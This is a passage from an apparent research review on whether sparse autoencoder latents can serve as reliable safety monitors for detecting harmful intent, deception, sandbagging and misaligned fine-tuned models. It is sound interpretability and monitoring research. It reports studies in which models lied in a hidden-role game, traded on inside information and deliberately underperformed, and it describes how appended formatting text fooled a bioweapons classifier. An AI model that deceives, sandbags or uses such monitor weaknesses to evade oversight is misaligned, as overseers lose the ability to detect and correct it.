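BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens. With 25 to 50 million tokens, both SAEs rebuilt activations almost as well as the reference, and their best single latent for a given concept was about as accurate as the reference's. A researcher therefore can't use either result to judge whether the individual latents have stabilized.

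Even these match rates may overstate how often features come back when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed. In two of three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the two runs had started from the same random weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the amount of data grows, SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples will converge on the same latents, but only if every best solution to the training problem contains the same latents and training finds one of these solutions. Researchers disagree about whether real SAEs meet these conditions.

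### Training more consistent dictionaries

One remedy is to penalise large weights in the SAE. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for Pythia-70M. Among latents that remained usable, the share passing the strict matching test rose from under 2% to about 35%.

However, about 90% of the latents died during training. With 40 active latents per token, 1,699 remained, and 35% of these is about 600, compared with at most about 330 in the unpenalised dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by shrinking the dictionary to a suitable size, but they did not compare it with an ordinary SAE that started with about 1,700 latents. A smaller dictionary may also lack the latent a developer wants.

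Fewer than 10% of latents in Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalised SAEs had a match by direction, whereas Lim and colleagues found that 64% matched in both other dictionaries for the same model at about the same layer. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as large, which could explain some of the gap, as could differences in the length of training. In Lim and colleagues' runs, among latents that matched in either all or none of the other dictionaries, the share that matched in all rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

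Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, instead replace the encoder. As O'Neill and colleagues had shown, a one-step encoder can't always find the best sparse description of an activation. Choi and colleagues suspected that training a dictionary on these flawed descriptions makes it inconsistent. Their method has three steps:

1. For each activation, solve the Lasso problem with the current dictionary to find which latents should be active.
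2. Refit the strengths of those latents without the penalty, which had shrunk them.
3. Update the directions to reduce the reconstruction error, with an extra penalty if latents that fire together have very similar directions.

They tested the method on two language models and two vision models. The average similarity between matched directions in different runs was 0.84, about 18% above the average of six kinds of SAE but only 2% above the best of them. The average correlation between activations was 0.78, or 13% above the best alternative, and this larger gain is more useful for a monitor. The method takes more compute to train than an ordinary SAE, and the tests covered only small models.

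The extra penalty in step 3 was important for measuring consistency as well as achieving it. Without it, the directions matched slightly better across runs, but thousands of latents in each dictionary were duplicates, which can raise an average match score without adding information.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether more consistent dictionaries are more accurate. In artificial data where the true directions were known, methods whose dictionaries agreed more across seeds tended to recover those directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. This supports using consistency as a sign of quality when the true directions are unknown. But real activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions, and different runs could then agree on the same wrong answer.

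Another approach combines several dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-copies, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. The average accuracy of the best single latent for a concept rose only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.673. A modest number of source dictionaries was enough, but training them still multiplies the compute required.

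### The latent chosen for a named concept

The average reproducibility of all latents may not apply to the one a researcher picks for a concept. Researchers select for latents that detect something people can name, and these might be more reproducible than the rest. The best evidence comes from *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), which studied SAEs for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Jedryszek and Crook took 35 labelled concepts and found the latent with the highest F1 score for each concept in each of 21 layers, which gave 735 winners. They then looked for these latents in two dictionaries trained with other seeds.

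Winners with higher F1 scores also tended to have closer matches in the other dictionaries, with a rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this came from differences between types of concept:

| Type of concept | Average F1 score | Winners with a strict match in both other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Which amino acid is present | 0.84 | 56% |
| Local shape of the protein chain | 0.67 | 16% |
| Biological function | 0.21 | 15% |

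Within a type of concept, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19, so a winner's score gave little indication of whether that winner would come back. The winners for local shape are the most worrying case, because they detected their concepts fairly well but rarely had a counterpart in both other dictionaries.

Jedryszek and Crook also examined five latents that fired on specific functional sites, four of them on places where proteins bind zinc. Independent annotations confirmed what these latents detected. For example, one fired on nine of the 23 occurrences of a short sequence found in certain enzymes, and nowhere else in the proteins that contained this sequence. All five fell below the study's cutoff for stability, so discarding unstable latents would have removed them. The researchers looked for a subspace that these latents shared across seeds and found no evidence of one, but five latents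 are too few to settle whether one exists.

These results may not carry over to language models. The SAEs had 2,048 latents, with 256 active at a time, on activations of only 384 dimensions. The conditions of the atomic theory can't hold there, because any 512 directions in 384 dimensions are linearly dependent. Lim and colleagues found that almost nothing was stable with 256 active latents in a 512-dimensional model. A sparser dictionary for Boltz-1 might produce more reproducible winners.

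If the best latent for a concept doesn't come back, the new dictionary may still contain a different latent that detects the concept equally well. Choi and colleagues tested the best single latent for each of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Pythia-160M. For an ordinary TopK SAE, the average score was 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, and it varied by less than 0.01 across three seeds. This suggests that researchers can often find a latent that performs as well as the original without recovering the original itself, although an average over 113 tasks can hide large changes in individual ones.

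To find out why the selected feature changes, researchers have to separate the effect of the dictionary from that of the selection rule. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) make this possible in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, which studies models that predict outcomes for intensive-care patients. They first train a dictionary to rebuild the model's internal states, then freeze it and train a selector to find the parts of the dictionary that account for each prediction. Researchers can therefore retrain the selector alone, or the dictionary and then the selector, and compare how much the selection varies.

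The same approach would work for a deception latent in a language model. Suppose a researcher trains ten dictionaries and, in each one, uses the same rule to select a latent from each of 100 half-samples of the labelled prompts. If the rule selects the same latent 95% of the time within each dictionary, but the selected latents rarely match across dictionaries, more labelled examples won't fix the mismatch. If the selected latents have different directions but fire on the same prompts, the researcher has a reproducible detector but no good reason to call any one direction the model's representation of deception.

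Checking whether a single latent reappears reliably takes more dictionaries than most studies train. If a latent reappears in two out of two retrained dictionaries, its true reappearance rate could still be as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. Five matches out of five raise this lower limit to 55%, and ten out of ten raise it to 74%. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is above 95%, and showing that would take a match in all of 59 retrained dictionaries.

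## How well does one feature detect a safety-relevant concept?

A latent that reappears in every retrained dictionary can still be a poor detector of the concept it is named after. To measure how well it detects the concept, researchers compare it, on the same labelled examples, with a probe that may use several latents and with a dense probe, which reads the full activation vector. Most report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

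### One latent, twenty latents and a dense probe

In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how well latents detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They labelled each request by the user's intent, regardless of whether the model refused. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts than a dense probe, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

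Two additions made the task harder. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply, and some prompts set a harmless task on harmful-sounding text, such as counting its words. The 4,046 training prompts used four jailbreaks and two of these harmless tasks. A shifted test set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources, including requests that models often refuse by mistake. It used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, which were repeating a text in capitals and listing synonyms for its key words.

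The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Five latents closed most of the gap, and about twenty could fit the training data, but these sparse probes did noticeably worse on the shifted set. Results were similar whether the researchers chose the latents by difference in mean activation or by L1-penalised regression.

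More examples can't help a latent that fails on its own training data. It may fail because latents are often exactly zero. Suppose a latent is zero on every harmless request but also on 30% of harmful ones, perhaps because of absorption. Those harmful requests tie with every harmless one, so the AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and no threshold can separate the tied requests. If five such latents missed harmful requests independently, all five would be zero on only 0.24% of them, and a probe combining the five could reach an AUROC of at most 0.999. Real latents probably miss some of the same requests, so a real probe would need more than five to do as well.

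The SAE's reconstruction also lost some of the information. Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the reconstructed activations and compared it with one trained on the originals. It scored only 0.002 lower on new prompts from the familiar sources, but 0.048 lower on the shifted set. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data reduced the 0.048 deficit to 0.039 and closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and dense probes.

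A dense probe is a single direction, since it multiplies the activation by one list of weights. One direction in Gemma's activations therefore separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but no latent in these dictionaries matched it well enough to do the same. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of reasons: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, and the dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones.

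Single latents did help the researchers inspect the data. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless set contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the dense probe too.

### Marks's objection and Nanda's answer

The Google DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this result and similar ones from other groups. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that sparse probing doesn't test whether SAEs represent concepts crisply or completely. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, a sparse probe on its latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise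 better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that a fairer test would let people choose which latents the classifier may use, based on their understanding of them.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, answered that this experiment was only one of his reasons. He said that attempts at other practical tasks had also failed, SAEs had turned out to have many flaws, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. He would have been happy with a slightly worse score, but he thought a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad.

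Marks's objection is strongest against using the shifted test set to judge SAEs in general. It doesn't weaken the evidence against the claim that one latent in these dictionaries detects harmful intent, because such a latent would at least have fitted the training data. But the failure to fit that data could be due to either the SAE or the concept. Another commenter on the exchange suggested that a latent might track the model's own version of harmful intent, which overlaps heavily with the labellers' version but isn't identical to it. That latent would do worse than a dense probe on the labellers' examples, but might do better at predicting whether the model will refuse.

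### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

Harmful intent is only one concept, and a dense probe trained on 4,000 clean examples is hard to beat. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore looked for conditions that might favour latents. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from whether a headline appeared on the front page to whether one sentence follows from another. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half the labels, or changed the kind of text between training and testing. Their main SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B.

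For the scarce and unbalanced data, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods would help a researcher. For each task, the researcher picks the method that scores best on validation data and only then measures it on test data, so the SAE probes can't look good just because someone tried many and reported the luckiest. Adding them brought no average improvement. For flipped labels and shifted text, they compared SAE probes directly with a dense logistic regression, and the SAE probes again did no better on average.

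A single latent can work very well on one kind of text and fail on another. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 in French translations of the same sentences. It did not fire on the French phrase at all, which tests on English text alone would not have revealed.

Kantamneni and colleagues also ran a test similar to the one Marks had in mind. For three of the tasks with shifted text, they had a language model rank the top eight latents by relevance, based on descriptions of each. On two of these tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. Accidental patterns therefore explained only part of the loss, and the relevant latents themselves often failed to generalize to the shifted text.

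The most favourable case for a single latent came from a well-known grammar dataset with bad labels. One latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences had an AUROC of 0.76, but many of its apparent errors were sentences that the dataset had wrongly labelled as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. On those examples, the single latent beat both a probe with 128 latents and the dense probe, probably because probes with more weights can more easily learn the labellers' mistakes. Over the whole set of corrected labels, however, all three were about equally accurate.

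A search can also miss a good latent because of the labelled sample it uses. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. On questions about a given passage, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and the dense probe about 90%. For both, accuracy on other kinds of question ranged from good to poor. At one layer, the dictionary contained good latents for equations and for questions about celebrities, but a search using only the passage questions missed them. Combining several of the top latents improved accuracy on the passage questions, but on other kinds of question it did no better than the best single latent.

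### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in 2024, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about bioweapons, using latents from a small model and from Claude 3 Sonnet. Their classifier was an L1-penalised regression on the whole dictionary, and it used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt rather than only the activation on the last token.

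The latents did about as well as the raw activations, or slightly better, on prompts written by a language model, but in the tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, the raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. The latents had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for the raw activations. For that test, Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary trained mostly on biology text. They described all of this work as preliminary.

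Kantamneni and colleagues argue that the dense classifier in this comparison was too weak. Bricken and colleagues had also taken each raw activation coordinate's highest value over the prompt, but a single coordinate usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum isn't very informative. On their own tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the alternatives 2.2% of the time when both read only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole prompt, then fell to 8.7% when the dense classifiers could also learn which tokens to use. They had no access to Anthropic's data, so they couldn't check whether the bioweapons task was one where SAE probes still win.

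The bioweapons work also shows how an accidental pattern can make a classifier easier to fool. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. The researchers wrote three endings in that style and added each to 300 harmful prompts. The latent classifier and the dense classifier both rated nearly all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless. The dense classifier had learned the same pattern, but the latents made it much easier to find. Endings based on the dense classifier's largest weights fooled either classifier far less often.

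Bricken and colleagues also built small decision trees to make a classifier that people could read. One tree used three latents: one for dangerous pathogens, one for turning something into an aerosol, and one for keeping a pathogen viable. The trees were less accurate than the regression, but this one suggests why it may be wrong to look for a single "bioweapons latent". Each latent covers only part of the concept, and on its own it might also fire on innocent text, such as a question about an asthma inhaler or vaccine storage.

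### Latents for deception

A deception detector has to respond when a model is lying, and a latent that responds to text about lying may not. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game based on the board game Secret Hitler. Each model received a transcript in which it secretly led one faction and the other players were asking which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game, and all 38 models lied at least once.

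The researchers then looked at latents for Gemma 2 with existing machine-written labels related to deception. The latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The game is about hidden roles, so that latent might well activate for an honest player too. It would count as a lie detector only if it did not activate on true answers in the same game.

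This is good evidence against choosing a latent by its label, but weaker evidence that the dictionary has no latent for lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues picked these latents by their descriptions, without searching the dictionary for latents that separate lies from honest answers. Machine-written labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, although its label described names of researchers and scientific authors.

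In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues searched for latents by activation. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade shares on inside information, and compared activations on prompts where it made the trade with those where it refused. The latents clearly separated the two groups, but the most useful ones for doing so concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These are signs that a trade is happening, so they may not help detect dishonesty in other settings.

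Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested latents more broadly. They trained two probes for Gemma 2 27B on 1,000 chat examples covering invented facts, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other types of lie. One probe used the model's activations, and the other used all 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary. The last column below gives a rough ceiling. For each type of lie, they asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and trained a probe on half of the resulting activations.

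| Type of lie | Dense probe | Probe on all latents | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false, such as that the model is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Choosing wrong answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

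The two probes performed about the same, and both were near chance or below it on three of the four types of lie. A score of 0.31 means the probe scored an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 69% of the time. Reversing the probe would fix this, but a developer would need labelled lies of that type to know to reverse it. Moustafa and colleagues used the whole dictionary, so their results don't rule out a single latent that works better on new types of lie. But a researcher would have to find that latent without examples of those types.

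The information a detector needs may still be in the activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a dense probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-played deception. Its AUROC was 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They expressed the activations along their 100 main axes of variation and searched for the axes that worked best on each new kind of deception. Probes that used 14 or 15 of these axes, with weights still learned from the role-play data, reached 0.929 and 0.832. The search used labelled examples of each new kind of deception, so although these scores are possible, a developer could not expect them in practice.

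Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose the axes without those labels. A language model read the examples at both ends of each axis and judged whether the contrast was likely to apply elsewhere. The 19 axes it rated highest raised the AUROC to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. This somewhat supports Marks's view that human-readable descriptions can help a classifier generalise. However, the method still used 19 directions, and it didn't need an SAE because the axes came from ordinary principal component analysis.

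*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to underperform. One candidate for detecting this sandbagging was a latent labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect. It fired much more on evaluations than on ordinary chat, but its activation strength was only weakly related to how much the model underperformed. An auditor could reasonably have treated the latent as a reason to investigate, but not as a measure of sandbagging.

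### Harmful requests and unsafe responses

A perfect detector of harmful requests would be a poor detector of unsafe behaviour. Suppose users send a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses 950 of them. The detector flags all 1,000, but only 50 of the responses are unsafe. It also misses any misbehaviour that follows a harmless request, such as the model lying about whether its code passed a test.

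*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refuses. A dense probe trained to recognise harmful requests scores the prompt 0.998, while one trained to predict unsafe responses scores it 0.069. Both scores are right, because the request is harmful but the model's response is safe.

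The second probe reads only the prompt's final token, before the model has written anything. On requests not seen in training, it predicted unsafe responses with an AUROC of 0.983. Among harmful requests alone, it still reached 0.973, so it wasn't just detecting harmful topics. For three other models, the overall AUROC was between 0.889 and 0.938. Other language models labelled the responses, so the probe may have learned some of their errors.

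Behaviour labels can also correlate by accident with something irrelevant. In another of the paper's tests, which changed the persona the model was asked to adopt, the length of Llama's response alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.995. A latent that responded to length would have looked like an excellent safety feature on that data.

Li and colleagues used dense probes, so it remains open whether a single latent could distinguish requests the model will refuse from requests it will answer. Selecting a latent by comparing HarmBench with Alpaca can't settle this, because those labels describe the requests rather than how the model responds. A researcher would have to collect and label the model's own responses, then rerun the selection rule with those labels.

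### A latent that identifies misaligned models

The best result for a single latent comes from OpenAI's study of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. Wang and colleagues measured how much the "toxic persona" latent's average activation rose after each fine-tuning. The size of this increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all the types of training data they examined.

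The latent's activation also rose before the score on the standard misalignment test did. When 5% of the training examples contained malicious code or bad health advice, activation had already risen substantially, but the test score was still 0%. The score rose as well when the share of bad examples was larger. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, even though the researchers had not selected it for that kind of behaviour and the model scored 0% on the same test.

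This is easier than monitoring individual requests, because the researchers compared a model before and after fine-tuning on the same prompts, and usually averaged over 44 of them. If fine-tuning raises a latent's activation by half a standard deviation, the AUROC on one prompt is only 0.64. Averaged over 44 independent prompts, the same rise amounts to 3.3 standard deviations and the AUROC is 0.99. In the OpenAI study, a single prompt was sometimes enough, probably in part because comparing the same prompt before and after training removes the differences between prompts.

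The perfect score may also slightly overstate how well the latent detects misalignment. Wang and colleagues found the latent using some of the same misaligned models they later classified, and they knew which behaviour they were looking for. They partly addressed this by ranking the latents again using only activations on the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment test. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. A developer who didn't know what to expect would have to read through about a hundred latents, which is feasible.

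The toxic persona latent is only one of the latents involved in misalignment. Models trained on obviously bad advice activated latents for sarcasm, while those trained on subtly bad advice activated one for understatement. In four open-weight models, Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Monitoring only the toxic persona latent could therefore miss a model that is misaligned in another way.

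### Dictionaries with random parts

Even a latent that detects a concept on new data may owe its success to the size of the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with some of their parts fixed at random values. They made three versions:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and training adjusts only the encoder.
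- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- In the frozen encoder, each latent keeps random encoder weights, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.

The same study then used the sparse probing test from *SAEBench* to measure how accurately a single latent detects concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents and were built for Gemma 2 2B. The partly random ones scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

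Some of these dictionaries are less random than their name suggests, because a similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The version with a frozen encoder is the most informative for detection, because a latent's activation depends on its encoder weights and offset, not on its direction. In one comparison, this version scored 0.65 and the fully trained dictionary scored 0.70, so random encoder weights achieved three-quarters of the trained dictionary's improvement over guessing.

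A short calculation shows how this can happen. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to a given concept direction will have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. Suppose the concept shifts activations by ten standard deviations, with equal noise in every direction. A dense probe would almost never make a mistake. The shift along the closest random direction would be 0.9 standard deviations, which is enough for 67% accuracy.

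The best random direction stays at 67% on new prompts because it overlaps with the concept, whereas a latent that won by sampling noise would fall back to 50%. A held-out test therefore can't reveal that the direction was random.

A 1-sparse score of about 0.7 is therefore almost no evidence that the SAE has found one of the model's own concepts, since a partly random dictionary would often score nearly as well. A much higher score could still be good evidence, but a researcher needs to compare it with the best score from the same search, using the same labels, in a dictionary of equal size with a random encoder. If the trained latent scores 0.95 and the best random one 0.70, the dictionary's size can't explain the difference. Korznikov and colleagues suggest using their random versions as a routine check. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of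 SAEs themselves. They tested ordinary concepts such as news topics, so the gap between trained and random dictionaries could be larger or smaller for harmful intent.

A latent that passes this check may still score well because of an unrelated pattern in the examples. One latent in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it mostly fired on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop, while the human ones often ended with a space. The latent was probably a good punctuation detector, and the model may well use it as one, but its score is not evidence that the model represents who wrote a text.

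A latent that tracks the right concept may still not affect the model's output. Later layers could read the same information from other latents or from the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or they could ignore it. A probe only reads activations, so it would give the same score in each case. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the latent while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

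## Does the feature that best predicts a concept also drive the model's behaviour?

When a model is asked for the colour of grass, several latents for "green" may fire. Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic compared two of them in *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes. The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both fired on the same token, had similar top examples and promoted words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. But when the researchers asked for the hex code of green, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue. A score based only on when the two latents fire would not have shown which one produced the word "Green".

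### Why prediction and effect come apart

A latent's effect on the output depends on how strongly it fires and on how much the later layers respond to its direction. Scores such as the difference in mean activation measure only how strongly it fires. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI estimate the effect by combining the two. Let L be the model's loss on a given reply, which is higher when the reply is less probable. Resetting the activation a to its average ā along a latent's direction d changes the loss by about

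ΔL ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where g is the gradient of L, meaning how fast the loss changes as each number in the activation changes. The second factor is how far the activation lies above its average along d, and the first is how sensitive the reply is to that direction. This product is the latent's attribution.

Suppose latent P is 10 units above average, with a sensitivity g · d of −0.01, and latent Q is 2 units above average, with a sensitivity of −0.5. Removing P's excess raises the loss by an estimated 0.1, and removing Q's raises it by an estimated 1.0. A ranking by activation puts P first, although Q has ten times the effect. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the latent's activation a and its average ā.

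The feature that best predicts refusal could be responding to the request. A latent for weapons, for example, fires on a request about weapons whether the model then refuses or answers. The feature could also accompany refusal without causing it. Refusals tend to be formal, so a latent for formal language may fire just before most of them and predict them well, even if the model would refuse just as often without it.

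### Steering, removal and the controls they need

Researchers usually steer by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation, x + αd, to test whether the latent can produce the behaviour. They can also remove the latent's contribution, often called ablation, to test whether the behaviour depends on the latent.

Either test can succeed for the wrong reason, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a model. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned three models of eight or nine billion parameters on invented medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, then tried to stop the models from reproducing these details. They picked the latent whose suppression most reduced the probability of the private text, separately for each type of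 detail at three layers in each model, which gave 36 cases.

Of the 36 interventions, 17 met the usual standard, a clear fall in that probability on new examples. Lee and colleagues then added two requirements. The private text also had to drop in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and both effects had to be at least five times as large as those of a random direction of equal size, applied at the same tokens. Only one case passed, or three when the factor was lowered from five to two.

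At the middle layer tested in Gemma 2 9B, random directions reduced the probability more than the chosen latent did for all four types of detail. For names, the latent reduced it about a third as much as random directions did. A developer who measured only the probability would have attributed to the latent an effect that almost any disturbance of that size could produce.

Random directions can also be too weak a baseline. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction the model uses. Lee and colleagues therefore also compared each of several chosen latents with 20 others drawn at random from the same dictionary. In one Llama case, the chosen latent had a larger effect than the random directions but a smaller one than 14 of the 20 other latents. Partly random dictionaries provide a similar comparison in tests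 of detection.

Steered text must also stay coherent, because a broken reply may omit the private detail without being useful. In *Look Before You Steer*, a study of refusal, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) discarded replies that had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or were very improbable under the unsteered model. At one layer, this removed about 24% of the results. Their automatic refusal test, which looked for stock phrases, agreed with an independent judge on 78% of replies overall but only 50% at the strongest steering setting, where the model often produced repetitive nonsense.

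The side effects of suppressing a latent also matter. In the one case that passed all of Lee and colleagues' tests, suppression changed accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks by at most one percentage point, whereas in two cases that failed, accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points.

### Refusal has a shared core and many variants

Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's activations could raise or lower its rate of refusal, so refusal is a natural place to look for a single latent. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction covers different kinds of refusal. They built 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or often does decline. Some prompts were harmful, while others were too vague to answer, asked for something the model can't do, or treated the model as a person.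 One set contained harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Each of the 11 directions is the difference between the model's average activation on one set of prompts and its average on ordinary prompts. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B. Yet steering with any of them made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests, on a test set where the unsteered model refused half of each. The choice of direction affected how the model refused more than whether it refused. Some directions produced warnings about safety or the law, while others produced a statement that the model isn't human or a short expression of confusion.

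Joad and colleagues looked for an explanation by ranking the SAE latents in each set by the difference in their firing rate between refused and answered requests, just before the reply began. A small core of latents ranked high across the sets. Many others appeared in only one or a few sets, including some tied to legal disclaimers or to replies such as "I don't understand". The different directions seem to share this core, which would explain their similar effects.

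When Joad and colleagues steered with the average direction of the top ten latents for each set, refusals rose much as before. Ten randomly chosen latents had a far weaker effect, which did not rise steadily with steering strength. This is good evidence that the chosen groups influence refusal, but not that any single latent does. They had tried groups of one to 15 latents and found that groups much smaller than ten gave unstable results.

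The steered models also refused harmless requests, so the evidence doesn't support calling these latents a representation of harm. Some of the shared latents had an automatic label related to harm on one collection of prompts and a label about the model's abilities on another.

Removing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the model stopped refusing most requests of that kind, but it still refused roughly 30–50% of requests in the vague, unsupported and similar categories. A latent chosen from examples of one kind of refusal may therefore have little effect on another.

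### The best discriminator and the opening word

Kazei (2026) separated prediction from effect more directly in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, working mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba. The refusals were admissions of ignorance, not safety refusals. When asked about events after its training data ended, the model sometimes invented an answer and sometimes declined, nearly always with an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

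Kazei compared latents on 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers, using the model's state just before its first word. Latent 4314, which Kazei describes as a hedge about the present moment, separated the two groups best. Latent 2191 ranked fourth, since it fired on every refusal but also on 49% of the wrong answers. But its direction promotes "as", the word that begins the refusals. When Kazei added that direction on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, the most probable first word became a refusal opening in all 30. Random directions of equal size did not have this effect when the added vector was no larger than the state itself.

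A third latent, for apologies, fired on 97% of refusals. Adding its direction at strengths that had been enough for 2191 never made a response open with an apology. Kazei ran the full set of causal tests only on 2191, so 4314 might have some other effect on refusals. Still, the experiment shows that a researcher who kept only the best discriminator would have missed the latent that controls the opening word.

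Even latent 2191 did not control refusal as a whole. Only about a third of the altered replies became refusals. The others began with "As of" but then gave an answer, so a test that counted only opening words would have scored every reply as a success. Kazei got about the same share of refusals by forcing replies to begin with those words, without changing the activations. The latent's effect on refusal therefore seems to come entirely through the first word, although samples of 30 are too small to show that the two rates are equal.

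Similarly, a dense probe trained on the activations at the exact point of intervention separated refusals from wrong answers as well as any other direction in the study did, but it had the least effect when Kazei pushed the activations along it.

### The toxic persona latent

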